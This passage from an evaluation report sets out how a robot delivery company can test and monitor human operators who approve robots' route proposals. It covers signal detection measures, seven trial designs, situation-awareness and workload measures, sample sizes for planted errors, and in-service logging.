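The test should measure how often the operator accepts right advice (the hit rate), refuses wrong advice (the correct rejection rate) and steps in on time. For timing, the company can record the share of necessary interventions that reach the robot in time to work. If robot 7 will pass the last usable kerb in 30 seconds, even a perfect new route counts as a failure if it arrives after 35 seconds.

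Operators may like a display that doesn't help them reject wrong advice, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students with the fuller display trusted the adviser more and rated the system as more usable, but they did not reject its wrong advice any more often.

The company also needs a comparison, such as the old console. Each operator should use both versions, with half starting on each, so that practice doesn't favour either one. The test shouldn't give operators feedback that the job won't provide. The Western Australian students learned after every mission whether they had been right, but a fleet operator who approves a poor route may never find out.

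### Sensitivity and bias

Suppose a new display raises acceptance of right advice from 80% to 90%, while operators still accept 40% of wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between two possible reasons for the change. It assumes that advice varies in how sound it seems to the operator, who accepts it if it seems sound enough. Right advice usually seems sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice.

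Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between how sound right and wrong advice seem on average, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means the operator can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows how readily the operator accepts advice of either kind. Zero is neutral, and a negative number means a leaning towards acceptance. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

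H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.8) is 0.84, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25. The last column of this table shows what would have happened if the new display had only made people more agreeable:

| | Old display | New display | Same sensitivity, more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
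| Right advice accepted | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

The new display helps people tell right advice from wrong, but they have also become readier to accept advice. As a result, the whole gain comes from approving more good proposals, and they still approve 40 of every 100 bad ones. The company should therefore report both acceptance rates alongside d′ and c.

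The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. If the advice is right 75% of the time, operators with the old display make the right choice 75% of the time, but so would someone who approved everything without looking. The encyclopedia OECS gives an example from memory research in which two people both have a d′ of about 2, but one gets 84% of answers right and the other gets 74% because they are more inclined to say yes.

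An auditor should check two details of the calculation. The formula for c printed in OECS lacks the minus sign, which reverses its meaning. Rates of 0 and 1 also need a correction, because z has no finite value at either. The usual correction replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. An operator who accepts 90% of right advice and refuses every wrong proposal would score a d′ of 2.93 with 10 wrong proposals and 3.24 with 20, a difference due entirely to the correction.

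### Seven trials

The limits in the next table are design choices for robots that move at walking pace, and the company should replace them with its own before the first trial. Someone outside the product team should approve the new limits, because a team close to launch will be tempted to relax a limit it has just missed.

| Trial | What happens | What to record | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
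| Normal load | The operator serves 20 robots for two hours, with the usual mix of requests | Hit rate, waiting times and utilisation | Utilisation averages over 80%, or a robot waits in the road |
| Surge with one cause | Traffic lights fail and all 20 robots ask to cross; one also reports a smoking battery | Longest wait, and time to the area-wide instruction and the battery alert | A robot waits in the road, or the operator reaches the battery alert too late |
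| Planted faults | Some proposed routes use closed or flooded streets | Hit rate, correct rejection rate, d′, c and decision time | Operators accept more wrong advice than before, or over 5% of dangerous proposals |
| Silent failure | A robot's camera repeats an old picture while its radio reports "all well" | Whether the console or the operator detects it, and when | Neither stops the robot before its next road crossing |
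| Wrong human answer | A colleague following a script tells a robot that deep water is shallow | Whether the robot challenges the answer, and what evidence it shows | The robot acts on a dangerous answer that its sensors contradict |
| Delayed or lost link | Engineers delay commands by 1, 5 and 30 seconds, then cut the link | Age of the positions on the map, and what robots do with late commands | A robot uses an expired permission, or the map shows an old position as current |
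| Handover after quiet | After 45 minutes without a request, a robot needs a new route within 30 seconds | Time until a correct command reaches the robot | Operators miss the deadline in more than one trial in ten |

The company should begin in a simulator and repeat the physical trials on a closed street. It should not tell operators which trial is coming, because an operator who expects a silent failure will look for one.

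On the earlier queueing figures, the fleet of 20 would fail the first trial, with utilisation of about 84%. The company would have to cut the number of robots per operator, the number of requests or the time each request takes, and it is better to learn this in a simulator than during the first busy period of live operation.

The surge includes a battery alert to test whether the operator can miss an urgent request among 19 others that resemble each other. An operator might achieve a good average waiting time by working quickly through the crossings while the battery burns. The cause of the surge should also vary between sessions, since a console designed around failed traffic lights may work badly when the cause is snow.

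When an operator misses a planted fault, the company needs to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task and notes that people can miss a cue because of a poor interface, too little time, or lapses in attention, motivation or training. The log should therefore show whether the sign of the fault was on the screen, where, and for how long. If the closure of Mill Lane appeared only in a hidden panel, telling operators to concentrate won't help much.

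The trial in which the person gives a wrong answer needs a second version, where the robot's sensors cannot detect the hazard. In the first version, the robot can object to the answer, as the car in Austin should have done. Without grounds to object, the robot cannot catch the error, so the second version tests whether the console gives the person enough evidence to answer correctly in the first place.

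Engineers should also test the exchange with the link cut in one direction at a time. If commands arrive but acknowledgements don't, the operator may send the same command twice, which is harmless for "stop" but might not be for "move forward one metre".

After a failed trial, the company should fix the problem and repeat all seven trials, because a change that helps in one may cause trouble in another. For example, more frequent alerts might help operators notice the silent failure but make them miss the battery warning. The repeated trials should use new faults, since operators will remember the old ones. An auditor should receive the scripts, software versions, training records, raw logs, and a list of every trial the team excluded, with the reasons.

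### Measures that can mislead

SAGAT and SART are both meant to measure situation awareness, but most studies that compared them found no significant correlation between their scores. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion from 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. Self-ratings such as SART seem to reflect people's confidence and workload. They also depend on how the work turned out, so an operator who had a trouble-free shift may report good awareness despite missing much of what happened.

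SAGAT is the better choice in a simulator. In a pooled set of 152 studies, it detected the expected difference 85.5% of the time. This rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants, and separate analysis of each question or level of awareness. These figures assume the expected differences were real, but they are still much higher than the 64% for SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method), in which participants answer questions while the task continues.

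SPAM seems better suited to live work because it doesn't freeze the task, but operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so their answers may miss the most important moments. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for these effects found either. Some of the reviews still warn that freezes could disturb the task, so it is sensible to run SAGAT sessions separately from those that measure response times.

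Good performance doesn't prove good awareness either. An operator may send robot 7 down Church Street for the wrong reason and still keep it out of the flood. SAGAT questions such as "Which robots will be late if you do nothing?" can show when an operator succeeded by luck.

Workload ratings have a different weakness, because an operator who has stopped paying attention may also report a low workload. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews studies of people supervising partly automated cars. Drivers gave lower NASA-TLX scores after monotonous drives in which their vigilance had dropped. A manager who saw only the low score might conclude that such an operator could take on more robots.

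McWilliams and Ward also describe a better test, in which researchers stage a critical event during the drive and time the response. Vigilance falls mostly in the first 15 minutes of a task and then levels off, so the 45-minute quiet period in the table should be long enough to reveal most of the drop. But the drives they list lasted an hour at most, so some of the company's handover trials should come near the end of a full shift.

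NASA-TLX may be unreliable even when people are busy. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) compared it with another workload questionnaire on a computer task and found little evidence that the two agreed or detected the differences researchers care about. The ratings can still help identify a frustrating part of the console, but they shouldn't determine whether the console passes.

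The company also can't infer an operator's awareness from their workload. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles, but 30% of participants showed no correlation between awareness and either measure of workload. The average is useful for planning a fleet, but it is little help in judging whether a particular operator has lost track of the situation.

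Students are good enough for testing whether people can read a symbol or understand a warning, but the final trials need the people who will do the job, with the training and shift length they will have. The whole Western Australian session, including training, lasted only two hours.

### Measuring the communication itself

When a trial goes wrong, the record of messages can help show where. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) presents a tool called REFLECT, which an observer uses to log who speaks to whom as it happens and to add comments. The log can be drawn as a map in which thicker lines mean more messages between two parties. A fleet console can log its own messages, but an observer is useful for recording conversations between colleagues and calls to the emergency services.

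Suppose the map shows that an operator exchanged half of all messages with robot 12. The robot may have had a hard route, or it may have been asking the same question repeatedly. To tell these apart, two people can independently label a sample of the messages by purpose, such as request, answer, correction or repeat, and compare their labels. Many corrections suggest that the robot misinterprets commands. If the operator often asks for the same fact, the robot should probably send it without being asked.

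Testers should also measure each part of the total delay. Suppose an answer takes 40 seconds on average: 1 second for the network, 25 before the operator opens the request, 10 to read it and decide, and 4 to enter the answer. A faster network would save at most 1 second, while a clearer alert could save much more, unless the operator left the request unopened because another robot needed help. The console therefore has to record both when it displays a message and when the operator opens it.

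No particular number of messages is right. Few messages may mean that each side sends what the other needs, or that neither has noticed a problem. The company can tell which only by comparing the messages with what the operator did and knew.

### How many errors to plant

Ten planted errors are too few to tell a good display from a mediocre one. An operator who catches 60% of errors on average has a 17% chance of catching at least eight of the ten, and one who catches 80% has a 12% chance of catching six or fewer.

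To compare two displays with catch rates p₁ and p₂, the company can estimate the number of planted errors needed for each display as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For 60% and 80%, this is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.4

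so the company needs 79 errors for each display, or 158 in all. Telling 70% from 80% would take about 290 for each, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The formula treats every answer as independent, but ten answers from one operator tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the company must multiply the number of errors by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. That makes 150 errors for each display, or 15 operators with ten errors each. If the same operators use both displays, differences between people affect the comparison less, so fewer operators may be enough. They would need two sets of errors of similar difficulty, and half the operators should see the sets with the displays swapped.

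The error rate in a test also affects how many errors operators catch. Airport screeners miss a larger share of weapons in X-ray images when weapons are rare, because they become more willing to call a bag clear. A fleet operator who sees a bad proposal every few minutes in a test will probably catch a larger share of them than one who sees a bad proposal once a day. But testing at a realistic error rate takes longer. If 1% of proposals are wrong, 79 errors require 7,900 proposals. At about 100 proposals an hour, roughly what 20 robots generate in the queueing example, that takes about ten eight-hour shifts for each display. A reasonable compromise is to make errors frequent when comparing displays, then run fewer shifts at a realistic rate to see how far the catch rate falls.

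The 5% limit on dangerous proposals is even harder to demonstrate. If operators refuse all of 20 dangerous proposals, their true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 refusals in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

Most displays would probably fail such a test, since the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice even with the fuller display. The remedy may then be to have the console block the route itself when the closure or flood is already on record, rather than to change the display, and leave the operator to judge the cases the console can't recognise.

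### What to log in service

The trials show how operators behave while the system is new to them. After months of mostly correct proposals, they may begin to approve requests without reading them. For each request, the log should record the proposal and its evidence, when the console displayed it, when the operator opened and answered it, the answer, and what happened next. It should also record the software version, since an update can suddenly change the quality of the advice.

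Several trends would be a reason to investigate, though each could have a harmless cause:

| Trend | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators approve requests faster than anyone could read them | They recognise a familiar layout | Plant an error in an important detail and see whether they catch it |
| Hard requests take no longer than easy ones | A new display has made the hard ones easier | Compare catch rates for hard and easy planted errors |
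| The approval rate climbs towards 100% | The robots' proposals have improved | Have a second person review a random sample |
| Operators approve several requests within seconds | The requests share one cause | Check the causes, and merge the requests if they match |
| Operators often stop a robot just after approving its plan | Conditions in the street changed | Check what the screen showed at the moment of approval |

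Reading speed sets a minimum time for reviewing a request. A 15-word request takes nearly 4 seconds to read, so an operator who approves it after 1 second can't have read it all. A few such approvals are no cause for alarm, but the company should investigate if their share rises from 5% to 40% over three months.

Planted errors are the best way to tell whether approvals are getting faster through skill or inattention. Suppose the typical approval time falls from 6 seconds in January to 2 seconds in June. If the team caught 16 of 20 planted errors in both months, they have probably become quicker at the job. If they caught 16 in January but only 9 in June, they are probably reading less.

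Airports already run a version of this check, in which software inserts recorded images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The inserted images vary in difficulty and don't always look realistic, so a score based on a few of them doesn't reliably measure one person's ability. For the same reason, the fleet company should pool results across the team and not use them to discipline individuals.

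The company must keep a planted proposal from reaching a robot. The console can hold the operator's answer, record it and then reveal the test. It should also suspend planted errors during a real surge.

If the catch rate falls, reminding operators to be careful probably won't be enough, since a similar message did not help people whose trust in an adviser was inappropriate. The company should first find the requests that operators almost never refuse and that would do little harm if wrong, and let the robots handle those without asking. It can then repeat the planted-fault trial to see whether operators read the remaining requests more carefully.
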